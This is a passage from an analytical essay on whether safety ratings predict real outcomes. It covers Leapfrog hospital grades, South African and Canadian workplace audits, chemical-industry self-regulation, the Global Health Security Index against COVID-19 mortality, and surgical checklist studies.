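Since 2012, Leapfrog has also given hospitals a safety grade from A to F. A Leapfrog Group statement lists some of the 30 measures used at the time, including deaths among surgical patients, pressure ulcers and accidental cuts. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* (Badr, Nahle and colleagues, 2024) reports that outcome measures now make up half of the grade, and measures of structure and process the other half.

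A grade of this kind will correlate with outcomes even if the practices on its checklist do nothing. Suppose a grade S is the average of a practice score P and an outcome score O, which vary equally and have no correlation with each other. The correlation between the grade and the outcome score is then

r = 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71

The grade can also predict the next year's outcomes. If outcomes in successive years have a correlation of 0.5, and practices still don't matter, the grade's correlation with next year's outcomes is 0.5 × 0.71, or about 0.35. A patient may find this useful, but the prediction comes entirely from the hospital's past outcomes. To learn whether practices predict outcomes, an analyst has to test the practices half of the grade separately.

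Gonzalez and Ghaferi (2014), in *Hospital safety scores*, linked Leapfrog's grades to Medicare records. The few hospitals with a D or F had worse outcomes, including more deaths, but differences among hospitals with an A, B or C were negligible. The Medicare records came from 2009 and 2010, before Leapfrog issued any grades, so the study did not test whether grades predict later outcomes. The result is still disappointing, because the grades are partly based on outcomes. In 2023, only 159 of the 2,384 hospitals studied by Badr and colleagues had a D or F, so a grade that identified only the worst hospitals would not help most patients choose.

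Badr and colleagues compared Leapfrog's grades with the star ratings on Medicare's Hospital Compare website, treating an A as five stars, a B as four, and so on. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.37, lower than the average of 0.54 that Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found among ESG raters. Grades and stars matched for 30% of hospitals, compared with 24% expected if they were paired at random. Of the 688 hospitals with an A from Leapfrog, 87 had only one or two stars.

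Different weights for outcomes explain some of this, since outcomes and patient experience make up 88% of the star rating. But raters also disagree about outcomes. Leapfrog's data showed surgical objects left inside patients at 198 hospitals, while data from Healthgrades, a commercial rater, showed them at 444. Only 164 hospitals were on both lists. Healthgrades and the magazine *US News* rated heart attack survival differently at 47% of the hospitals they both assessed. The raters use different time periods, patients and statistical adjustments, so a safety score could appear to predict one rater's outcomes but not another's.

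### Why the practice scores predicted so little

Hospitals may have exaggerated their safety practices, since more than half of those in Smith and colleagues' data gave themselves a perfect score on every practice measure except one. But even honest answers can be uninformative. The hand hygiene measure asked whether a hospital had hand-washing protocols, not how often staff washed their hands, as Jennifer Meddings, the study's senior author, explains in Gavin's *Honesty May Not Be the Best Policy for Hospital Safety Grades*. Hospitals also supplied the treatment figures that Werner and Bradlow used, and those did predict deaths, so self-reporting is probably less of a problem than asking about written rules.

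Under Leapfrog's grading, a hospital with gaps in its safety practices could also get a better grade by not reporting them. Smith and colleagues simulated the effect of reporting on 1,080 hospitals that had not reported their practices. They found that 54% would have dropped by at least one letter grade if they had scored at the 10th percentile, even with unchanged infection rates, and 54% would have risen by at least one if they had received the highest scores.

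When nearly everyone has a high score, there is also little variation left to predict anything. Volunteering can have the same effect, if hospitals with poor practices avoid the survey. Suppose the score would have a correlation of r with safety across all hospitals, but varies only u times as much among those that respond. In a simple linear model, the correlation among them is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

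With r = 0.30 and u = 0.5, this gives a correlation of about 0.16, which a study of 155 hospitals would have only an even chance of detecting. Hospitals differ a lot when someone tests their systems. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* reports that 112 hospitals scored from 0.30 to 0.97 out of 1 on Leapfrog's evaluation of electronic prescribing. Limited variation can't explain the small differences in the accreditation study, though, because that study covered most US hospitals and did not rely on survey volunteers.

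Some of the practices, such as a procedure for informed consent, may also have little to do with deaths. Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association told Thomas that most of the practices were worth adopting and could avert errors, but were unlikely to have prevented deaths. This would explain the mortality results but not the infection results, because hand washing should reduce infections. Detection bias may have hidden some of that reduction, since hospitals that test more patients find more infections.

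## Safety audits and certification in mines, chemical plants and nuclear power

Hospitals filled in Leapfrog's safety questionnaire themselves. Many mines and factories pay auditors to visit and score them instead, which should leave less room for exaggeration. Researchers have compared these audit scores with injuries and deaths since the 1980s. They have also studied a chemical industry programme that accepted companies' own reports without checking them.

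### Star ratings in South African mines

The International Safety Rating System began as a scheme of the International Loss Control Institute, based in the US state of Georgia. An auditor checks a site's safety management against a long list of items and awards up to five stars.

Eisner and Leger (1988), in *Safety in South African mines*, found that injury rates in the country's underground gold and coal mines had fallen rapidly over a decade while death rates had stayed the same. The death rate in underground coal mines was eight times Britain's. Mines can leave minor injuries out of their records much more easily than deaths, so Eisner and Leger concluded that the fall in injuries did not show that mines had become safer. *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety* (Hedlund, 2014) reports that they suspected the Five-Star scheme had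 encouraged mines to report fewer injuries. In a second paper, Eisner and Leger compared mines' star ratings with their accident rates and found no correlation.

Hedlund objects that this second result may be weak evidence about the audits, because most of the mines already had four or five stars and a correlation is hard to detect when scores hardly vary. Guastello (1991) also found no effect on accidents, using data from South African gold mines, Australian coal mines and North American companies. Hedlund has the same objection to that study, and Guastello later withdrew its significance tests.

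The objection means that the audits have not been proven to fail, but it doesn't make star ratings more useful to a miner choosing where to work. Leger estimated that a black miner who spent twenty years underground had a one in thirty chance of dying in an accident there. In 1995, a public commission of inquiry noted that very large disasters had continued at mines with high ratings, and said it had no basis for encouraging such systems.

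### Stars in South African factories

Hedlund tested a descendant of the rating system on manufacturers. South Africa's National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) ran it, and its auditors scored about 300 components, such as whether workers stacked goods safely, to give an effort score out of 100. They also counted incidents over the previous year that made a worker miss at least one shift. Five stars required an effort score of at least 91 and no more than one such incident per 200,000 hours worked, or about one a year for every 100 workers. The rating therefore included a safety outcome, as Leapfrog's letter grades do.

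Hedlund got usable replies from 234 companies, covering 592 audits from 1997 to 1999. He counted only deaths and permanent disabilities, such as the loss of a limb, because companies are less likely to leave these out of their records. The table shows yearly rates per 10,000 workers.

| Rating | Deaths | Permanently disabling injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Three stars or fewer | 1.19 | 10.0 |
| Four stars | 1.50 | 3.75 |
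| Five stars | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| Elite award above five stars | 0 | 2.43 |
| All South African manufacturing | 1.28 | 18.15 |

Hedlund's study found an association between stars and injuries, but it did not test whether stars predict later injuries, because the ratings and injuries come from the same three years. Hedlund nonetheless calls the stars a "sound although imperfect predictor" of injuries. The zero in the table is partly a result of the award's rules, because only companies with no deaths could compete for the elite award.

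The comparison with the rest of manufacturing is less circular. The rated companies had 74% fewer disabling injuries than expected from the national rate (107 compared with 419), but only 23% fewer deaths (29 compared with 37.6), and the difference in deaths was not significant at the 5% level. Hedlund suggests that deaths may have different causes from injuries, or that the national statistics are inaccurate. The companies supplied their own figures, so incomplete reporting could also explain some of the gap, as it may have in the mines.

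Companies could also avoid an audit at a bad moment. One safety officer hid two contractors' deaths from NOSA by letting the rating lapse until the deaths fell outside the year that auditors examined. Hedlund reduced this problem by carrying ratings over into years without an audit. He also asked companies whether they could hide a sensitive issue from an auditor. Those that said they could had worse attitudes to safety, but their star ratings were not clearly lower.

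An audit can also be accurate without measuring how safely a site operates. After a fatal accident at a Swedish plant, the certifier DNV said it had certified only that a management system existed, not that the plant followed it.

### Canadian certificates and injury claims

The best evidence for audits comes from Canada's Certificate of Recognition (COR) programmes. An employer sets up a safety management system and passes an audit, usually with a score of at least 80%. In return it can pay less for workers' compensation insurance.

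In British Columbia, Christopher McLeod's team compared 5,106 certified firms with about 205,000 others. The certified firms had 12–17% lower rates of injuries serious enough to cause time off work, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* (2016). The largest differences were in forestry and construction. Rates of claims for medical costs alone did not differ.

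In *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018) matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta to uncertified firms of similar size in the same industry, and compared how injury rates changed after certification. For example, if certified firms went from 4 injuries per 100 workers to 3 while similar firms went from 4 to 3.5, the certified firms' rate would be 14% lower than expected. This design controls for constant differences between firms and measures the outcome after certification.

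Certified firms had a 14% lower rate of lost-time injuries from 2001 to 2015. But their rate of disabling injuries, which also include those that put a worker on modified duties, was only 3% lower. Part of the 14% difference may come from firms giving injured workers modified duties instead of time off. If a firm has 100 disabling injuries, 50 of them with lost time, and it gives modified duties to seven people who would otherwise have stayed at home, its lost-time injuries fall by 14% even though just as many workers are hurt. The insurance discount gives firms a reason to do this. However, from 2011 to 2015 certified firms also had 13% fewer disabling injuries, which a move to modified duties can't explain.

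McLeod and colleagues are cautious about concluding that certification audits reduce injuries. A firm may seek a certificate just when a new manager starts taking safety seriously, in which case injuries would have fallen without the audit. Regulators can avoid this problem by choosing workplaces for inspection at random, as California has done. The problem matters less to someone who only wants to identify safer firms.

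In Alberta, firms with lower audit scores also had more injury claims. The scores and claims came from the same year, though, so a recent accident could have influenced the auditor. Among employers with up to ten workers, who take a separate audit, neither the certificate nor the score was associated with injuries. Almost half of these audits gave a score of 100%.

In British Columbia's construction industry, firms that scored 96–100% on the COR audit had clearly lower injury rates than those that just reached the pass mark. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that six of the audit's 14 elements accounted for most of this difference, the most important being incident investigation and hazard assessment and control. As with the accounting sub-score in the company ratings, most of the information about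 outcomes seems to come from a few items closely related to them.

Claims for the programme sometimes go further than the evidence. IHSA runs the Ontario scheme, and its *28% safer workplaces with COR®* calls such a system a "guaranteed way" to make a workplace safer, because certified construction firms there had 28% fewer lost-time injuries. *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to…* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026), the academic evaluation of the Ontario programme, found no effect in small firms or outside construction.

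Researchers tested prediction more directly with Workwell, another Ontario audit. They compared the scores of 1,240 firms audited between 2007 and 2010 with the firms' later compensation claims, and could not establish that the scores predicted the claims. The items within each part of the audit agreed well with one another, with a reliability of at least 0.83, which again shows that internal consistency does not establish predictive validity.

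### Responsible Care and the firms that joined it

The US chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed after accidents such as the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but chose their own targets for reducing pollution. They assessed their own progress each year, without outside verification, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

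King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner, using public records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, as were large and well-known firms. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 points for members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, the difference in relative emissions was no longer significant, but this test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would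 make them look dirtier than they were.

Dirtier firms had more to gain from joining. Suppose membership costs every firm $1 million in fees and paperwork. A clean firm gains $500,000 from a better reputation, while a dirty one gains $3 million because campaigners and regulators would otherwise watch it closely. Only the dirty firm joins, which economists call adverse selection. The published audit discussed earlier has the opposite effect, because it costs a careless company more than a careful one. Moral hazard can add to the problem, because a firm has less reason to keep improving once it is a member.

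Expulsion or outside checks would make joining less attractive to a firm that didn't intend to comply. Large firms may still join in good faith. The industry's bad reputation hurts a company the size of DuPont so much that it can gain from improving that reputation, even if smaller firms contribute nothing.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later used a longer record, from 1988 to 2001, and a method meant to correct for firms' choice to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. Pollution across their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline.

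In a companion paper, however, the same two economists estimated that membership reduced industrial accidents by about three a year per 100 plants, or more than two-thirds. Both estimates depend on how well the method deals with self-selection, but they may well be compatible. An explosion can destroy a firm's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. A firm may therefore follow the accident-prevention code in its own interest and neglect the one on pollution. If so, membership would predict fewer accidents but more pollution.

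By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective schemes tend to have outside pressure and impartial checks.

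US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's account, which describes INPO as highly successful. INPO twice gave its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. There were few nuclear companies, and they hardly competed with one another, so the model may not transfer easily to other industries.

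### Asking workers about safety

Surveys of safety climate ask workers how much priority their managers really give to safety. Michael Christian and co-authors (2009) combined 90 studies of workplace safety. The mean correlation between safety climate and accidents, corrected for measurement error, was about −0.39 when researchers averaged the answers of each work group, and about −0.14 for individuals' perceptions. The group correlation is probably stronger because averaging cancels out personal differences between workers who experience the same conditions.

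A correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in accidents, which is a lot for a questionnaire. But many such studies count accidents that happened before the survey and may have influenced the answers. Jeremy Beus and co-authors (2010) separated studies by whether the injuries came before or after the survey, and found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries.

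Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes (2014) studied safety culture in nuclear power, where serious accidents are too rare to use as an outcome measure. They used a 2010 survey of 2,876 workers at 63 US sites and compared each site's average answers with measures such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and regulators' findings. Sites with better safety cultures did better on several of these measures. The association was clearer for measures from the same year than for those from the following year.

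With 63 sites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed weaker relationships. Regulators' findings also depend partly on judgement, and an inspector may look harder at a plant with a poor reputation. Still, unplanned shutdowns are physical events that plants must report, so detection bias affects them much less than minor injuries.

### The Texas City explosion

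On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The level gauge gave a false reading and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid escaped through a vent and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

In January 2007, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reported on safety at BP's five US refineries. It found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that process safety, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions from equipment, was under control. Most of the injuries in those rates came from other accidents, such as falls and cuts.

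Even perfectly recorded injury rates would be a poor guide to the risk of explosions. Suppose a refinery has ten recordable injuries a year and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a major explosion. If poor maintenance raises that chance to 1 in 100, the refinery will probably still have about ten injuries the next year. Injuries can even fall while the explosion risk rises. For example, managers who earn bonuses for a low injury rate may spend money on handrails when it was needed for testing alarms.

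Ordinary injury measures did predict deaths in the US mining data mentioned earlier, perhaps because the same rockfall can bruise one miner and kill another. In a refinery, how often workers slip on the stairs does not indicate whether the level gauge on a tower works.

### What process-safety indicators count

Process-safety indicators count weaknesses and failures on the path to a disaster. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that sorts them into four tiers:

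- Tier 1 covers leaks and other releases with serious consequences.
- Tier 2 covers smaller releases.
- Tier 3 covers occasions that put a safety system to the test, such as pressure rising past a safe limit.
- Tier 4 covers how well the site keeps up its defences, including overdue maintenance and safety equipment that fails inspection.

The lower tiers are useful because their events are common enough to compare. Take two plants where pressure rises dangerously once a year, and where an explosion follows only if three independent barriers all fail. At the first plant each barrier fails 5% of the time, and at the second 20%. The expected number of explosions a year is

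0.05³ = 0.000125 at the first plant, or one every 8,000 years

0.20³ = 0.008 at the second plant, or one every 125 years

The second plant is 64 times as dangerous, but it has a 92% chance of going ten years without an explosion, so its accident record will probably look as clean as the first plant's. But if each plant tests its barriers 100 times a year, the first can expect 5 failures and the second 20, and one year of tests would almost certainly rank them correctly.

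Real barriers are rarely independent. One power cut can disable three alarms, and a maintenance team that neglects one valve may neglect the others. The risk of all the barriers failing together is then higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

Companies can also game these indicators. A manager can clear a backlog of overdue maintenance by postponing the deadlines, and a plant that searches carefully for small leaks will report more of them. An outsider therefore needs to know how many tests a plant ran, who ran them and how many failed.

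### Why some studies found a link and others didn't

Using outside auditors does not guarantee that scores will correlate with safety outcomes. Outside auditors rated the South African mines, but the mines' star ratings did not correlate with accidents. How much scores vary seems to matter at least as much as who assigns them. Scores did not correlate with outcomes among those mines or Alberta's smallest employers, nearly all of which scored well, but they did among larger Canadian firms, whose scores varied more.

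The NOSA ratings, Alberta's audit scores and many of the climate surveys date from the same period as the injuries or a later one. The evidence is weaker where the score clearly came before the outcome. Workwell's scores did not predict later claims, and the nuclear survey was less closely related to the next year's performance than to the current year's. The COR certificate is the main exception, though it records only whether a firm passed.

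The results also depend on which outcome is measured. COR's results look better for lost-time injuries than for all disabling injuries, NOSA's look better for disabilities than for deaths, and Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. A safety score is therefore worth relying on only if researchers have tested it against the kind of harm in question. None of these studies tested an audit score against disasters on the scale of Texas City, and there have been too few of those for such a test to find much.

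## Pandemic preparedness scores and deaths from COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index came out on 24 October 2019, about two months before China reported the first cases of COVID-19, so the scorers could not have known how any country would cope with the disease. This avoids a weakness of many of the tests described so far, in which raters had already seen some of the outcomes.

### What the index measured

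Two US organisations produced the index with researchers from the Economist group: the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It covered 195 countries. Maruta and Moyo (2022), in *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, describe its structure as 140 questions, which feed into 85 sub-indicators, 34 indicators and six categories:

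- Prevention covers vaccination, laboratory safety and diseases that spread from animals.
- Detection covers laboratories, surveillance and staff who can trace an outbreak.
- Response covers emergency plans, exercises and communication with the public.
- Health system covers hospitals, staff, supplies and infection control.
- International norms covers treaties, financing and the sharing of data.
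- Risk environment covers political stability, government effectiveness, inequality and public trust.

The scorers relied on public information, so a country could lose points for not having written up a capacity it had, or gain them for a plan that nobody had practised.

The average score on the 2019 Global Health Security Index was 40.2 out of 100, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) warned that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The lowest US ranking in any category was 19th, for risk environment.

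Two years later the United States had the highest death toll in the world, at more than 700,000. Patel and Sridhar (2021) point out in *Toward better pandemic preparedness* that the United Kingdom had seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had called a "good outcome". The ranking looked bad, although death tolls depend on population and two countries are too few to validate or refute an index of 195.

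### Early studies found the wrong sign

Aitken and co-authors (2020) reported that the index predicted the burden of COVID-19, "but in the opposite direction". Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31 between the index and reported deaths per million people, so countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, studied only members of the OECD, which are mostly rich, and found that the index did not predict their responses either.

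The relationship between preparedness scores and deaths depended partly on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation between their scores and deaths per person was 0.52 early in the pandemic, absent by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. The virus probably reached the best-connected countries first, and they also tended to have high scores.

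Countries also differ in the share of deaths they record and in the age of their populations, and waiting doesn't fix either problem. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that six of every seven infections in Africa went undetected. This is detection bias again, because good laboratories raise both a country's preparedness score and the number of cases it finds.

### How two corrections change the sign

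Two hypothetical countries, A and B, have 10 million people each. Country A is well prepared for a pandemic, has an old population and is good at recording deaths. Country B has none of these characteristics. In a hypothetical reference country, COVID-19 killed 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else.

| | Country A (score 70) | Country B (score 30) |
|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 2 million | 0.5 million |
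| Younger people | 8 million | 9.5 million |
| Actual deaths | 18,000 | 15,600 |
| Share of deaths recorded | 95% | 20% |
| Recorded deaths per 100,000 people | 171 | 31 |
| Actual deaths per 100,000 people | 180 | 156 |
| Deaths expected at the reference rates | 24,000 | 9,750 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.60 |

Country A, the well-prepared country, looks more than five times worse on recorded deaths. Correcting for under-reporting nearly closes the gap. Country A looks better once age is also taken into account, because it has four times as many people at high risk and fewer of them died than expected from the reference rates.

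Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made both corrections for 183 countries. For the first, they replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, the number above what a country would normally expect. Excess deaths include people who died of COVID-19 without a test. For the second, they calculated

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

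where uᵢ is the COVID-19 death rate at age i in the United States, which they used as the reference, and pᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country. Before the age correction, scores and excess death rates had a correlation of 0.11, which was not significant. Afterwards it was −0.39. With income in the regression, a score 5 points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79.

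Ledesma and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, report the effect of each correction separately. At 300 days, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. The association became 7% fewer deaths after correcting for under-reporting, and 10% fewer after also correcting for age. The confidence interval for the final figure runs from zero to 19.5%. The correction for under-reporting changed the sign in this study, whereas the correction for age did so in the 2023 study.

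### Whose count of the dead?

The 2023 result depends on whose estimates of deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in their main analysis. When they repeated the analysis with estimates from WHO and *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared.

The estimates differ most for badly prepared countries. In countries that scored below 40, IHME's figures were generally two to three times WHO's. In the example above, halving Country B's deaths would lower its ratio to 0.80, about level with Country A. Cutting them to a third would lower it to 0.53, and the better-prepared country would look worse again.

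Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too heavily on reported deaths. They cite postmortem studies in Africa suggesting that official counts missed nine deaths in ten. These studies are a good reason to distrust low estimates, but they don't show that IHME's estimates are right. Almost all countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia lacked the data, so IHME predicted their excess deaths from other characteristics. If those characteristics correlate with the quality of government or health care, the model will assign more deaths to low-scoring countries whether or not they occurred.

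The age correction also assumes that risk rose with age everywhere as it did in the United States. There is some evidence that it rose less steeply in poorer countries. If so, the expected deaths for a young, poor country are too low and its ratio is too high, which again favours the index.

Risk environment was the only category associated with lower mortality under all three sets of estimates. Several of the researchers work for organisations behind the index, but they reported the null results plainly.

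### Preparedness and trust

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) had already allowed for under-reporting and age, and found no relationship between preparedness scores and outcomes. The *Lancet* study covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It treated infections per person and the share of infected people who died as separate outcomes, because preventing infections and treating the sick are different tasks.

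They first estimated what each country's infection and death rates would have been with average values for age, income, altitude and other background factors. Then they compared these standardised rates with 28 indicators, one at a time. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor WHO's preparedness evaluation was associated with either rate, nor were their main components. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low preparedness scores but also low standardised rates of infection and death.

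Trust predicted infections better than preparedness scores did. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption, but none of these factors was related to the share of infected people who died. If the associations with trust are causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%.

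Those numbers are large, but nobody has established that the relationship is causal. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after seeing how their neighbours and government handled the pandemic. More than 60% of the variation in infections also remained unexplained.

The order of the steps may have hurt the preparedness scores. Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income from the outcomes but not from the scores, and richer countries have higher scores. In a simple linear model, this shrinks the estimated effect of a score from β to

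β(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the score and income. If r were 0.7, the estimate would be about half its true size. Ledesma and colleagues put income and the score into the same regression, which avoids this. But the shrinkage affects any indicator related to income, probably including trust, so it can't fully explain why trust came out ahead.

### Reanalyses from 2025 and 2026

*The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, summarises a study they published in December 2025. They used the original 2019 scores, controlled for income and corruption, and analysed islands separately. Among non-island countries, higher scores predicted lower age-standardised excess mortality. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher would mean about 27 fewer. Among islands, scores did not predict excess mortality. Islands had far fewer deaths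 on average (59 per 100,000, compared with 193), probably because they could close their borders.

The split makes sense, although the researchers chose it after many islands were known to have done well in the pandemic. Their mortality figures come from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which IHME coordinates, so the result can't settle the disagreement with WHO's estimates.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records, to avoid relying on modelled deaths. It divided excess deaths by expected deaths, which removes much of the effect of age differences between countries. Higher preparedness scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but not clearly from 2022 to 2024. The relationship was weaker, and mostly no longer significant, when advanced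 and emerging economies were analysed separately.

Small samples matter more than limited variation, because in a group of 30 countries a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant. The standard deviation of the scores was about 9 points within each group and would be only about 10.6 across both if the groups were equal in size, so limited variation probably isn't the main reason. Jang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the index mostly reflects how developed a country is. That seems likely, but their data can't rule out a modest effect among similar countries, and the sample contains few poor countries.

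### Capacity and the decision to use it

The GHS Index's producers defend it in *Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic* by arguing that a capacity protects people only if governments are willing to use it. Ledesma and colleagues likewise describe the index as an inventory of resources and plans, not a predictive model. The United States fits this account. It ranked only 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted mortality, which they blame on conflicting state policies, slow approval of tests and mixed messages.

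The defence is reasonable, since preparedness doesn't help if leaders fail to use it. But if low mortality in high-scoring countries confirms the index and high mortality only shows bad leadership, no number of deaths can count against the index. Ledesma and colleagues come close to this reasoning when they conclude that preparedness works while denying that the index was meant to predict outcomes.

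The index was also meant to measure some of the factors that its defenders say it leaves out. Its risk environment category includes government effectiveness and public confidence. The United States ranked 19th in that category, which was its worst result but gave little warning, and even this relative weakness was not visible in the overall score.

One testable prediction of a fair version of the defence is that capacity should matter more among countries that responded in similar ways. Ledesma and colleagues tested something close to this by adding a measure of how strict each country's COVID-19 rules were. The estimated benefit of a 5-point higher score rose from 0.21 to 0.27, a small change in the predicted direction. However, they again used IHME's death figures, and strict rules don't necessarily mean that people obeyed them.

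A country's capacity should also affect results that depend less on political leaders, such as how soon it detects cases. Haider and colleagues found no correlation between the index and detection times, which is evidence against the index, but the later finding that better-prepared countries had more complete data supports it.

The hardest test is whether laboratories, plans and hospitals add anything to a prediction based on the quality of government. In the 2023 study, government effectiveness alone had a correlation of −0.60 with mortality, stronger than the −0.39 for the whole index. In Jang and colleagues' regression for 2021, which included all six categories and economic status, only detection and risk environment were significant. The other four may still matter, since the categories are correlated and the sample is small, but a few items would have forecast deaths better than the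 total.

### One pandemic, many countries

Data from 180 countries are not 180 independent tests. Neighbours caught the same waves at about the same time, and they often have similar scores. A rough correction for this is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρₓρₑ)

where n is the number of countries and m the number in each region. ρₓ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between regions, and ρₑ is the same share for the mortality that the scores don't explain. With ten regions of 18 countries and both shares at one half, 180 countries are worth about 34. A correlation would then have to reach 0.34 to be significant. The −0.39 in the 2023 study would still pass, but not by much.

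All these countries also faced the same virus, which killed mainly old people and spread through the air. A disease that killed children or spread through water could produce a different ranking. COVID-19 hardly tested the index's items on laboratory accidents and animal diseases, because a new virus has to emerge in only one country to reach the others, which have no chance to prevent its emergence.

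Even after generous corrections, the 2019 ranking did not put countries in roughly the right order for deaths from COVID-19. This comparison can't show that building up a country's capacities would have saved lives there, because countries with high scores differ from the rest in wealth, government and much else.

Comparing the current (2021) edition of the index with deaths in 2020 is partly circular, because the producers revised its questions partly in response to COVID-19. The revision made little difference in the 2023 study, where the two editions gave nearly identical results. The GHS Index (2021) also lets users choose their own weights. Users who choose weights to fit COVID-19 deaths will need data from another epidemic to test whether those weights have any predictive value.

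## Experiments on checklists, inspections and auditors

Most of the studies described so far compared organisations that had chosen their own practices. Such comparisons can test whether a score identifies the safer organisations, but they can't establish that a practice makes anyone safer, because careful organisations may adopt it and be safer for other reasons. In an experiment, someone else decides who adopts the practice, ideally at random.

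A practice can reduce deaths even if a score that counts it doesn't predict them. Suppose 4% of surgical patients would normally die at one hospital and 2% at another. If the first adopts a checklist that halves its deaths, both end up at 2%. An index that gives a point for the checklist then wouldn't predict which hospital has fewer deaths, although the checklist saves two in every hundred surgical patients at the first. A score can also predict accidents even if the practice it counts doesn't prevent them. For example, careful companies may be more likely to have written policies, even if the policies themselves have no effect.

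### Three studies of a surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include checking the patient's identity, giving antibiotics in the hour before the first cut and counting the sponges. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, before and after the checklist was introduced. The researchers had no control group, but they kept the study under a year so that general progress in surgery would have little time to affect the results.

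A much larger test came from Ontario, where the health ministry made hospitals report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in the three months after. This study had no control group either, but it included nearly every hospital in the province that performs surgery, so the result could not be due to a few enthusiastic volunteers.

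*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals all started without the checklist and adopted it one at a time, in random order, three to four weeks apart. The specialties still waiting served as a comparison for those already using the checklist, which helps to separate its effect from other changes over time.

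| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after | Before and after | Random order of introduction |
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 | 2 |
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 | 2,212 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 | 3,083 |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% | 1.6% to 1.0% |

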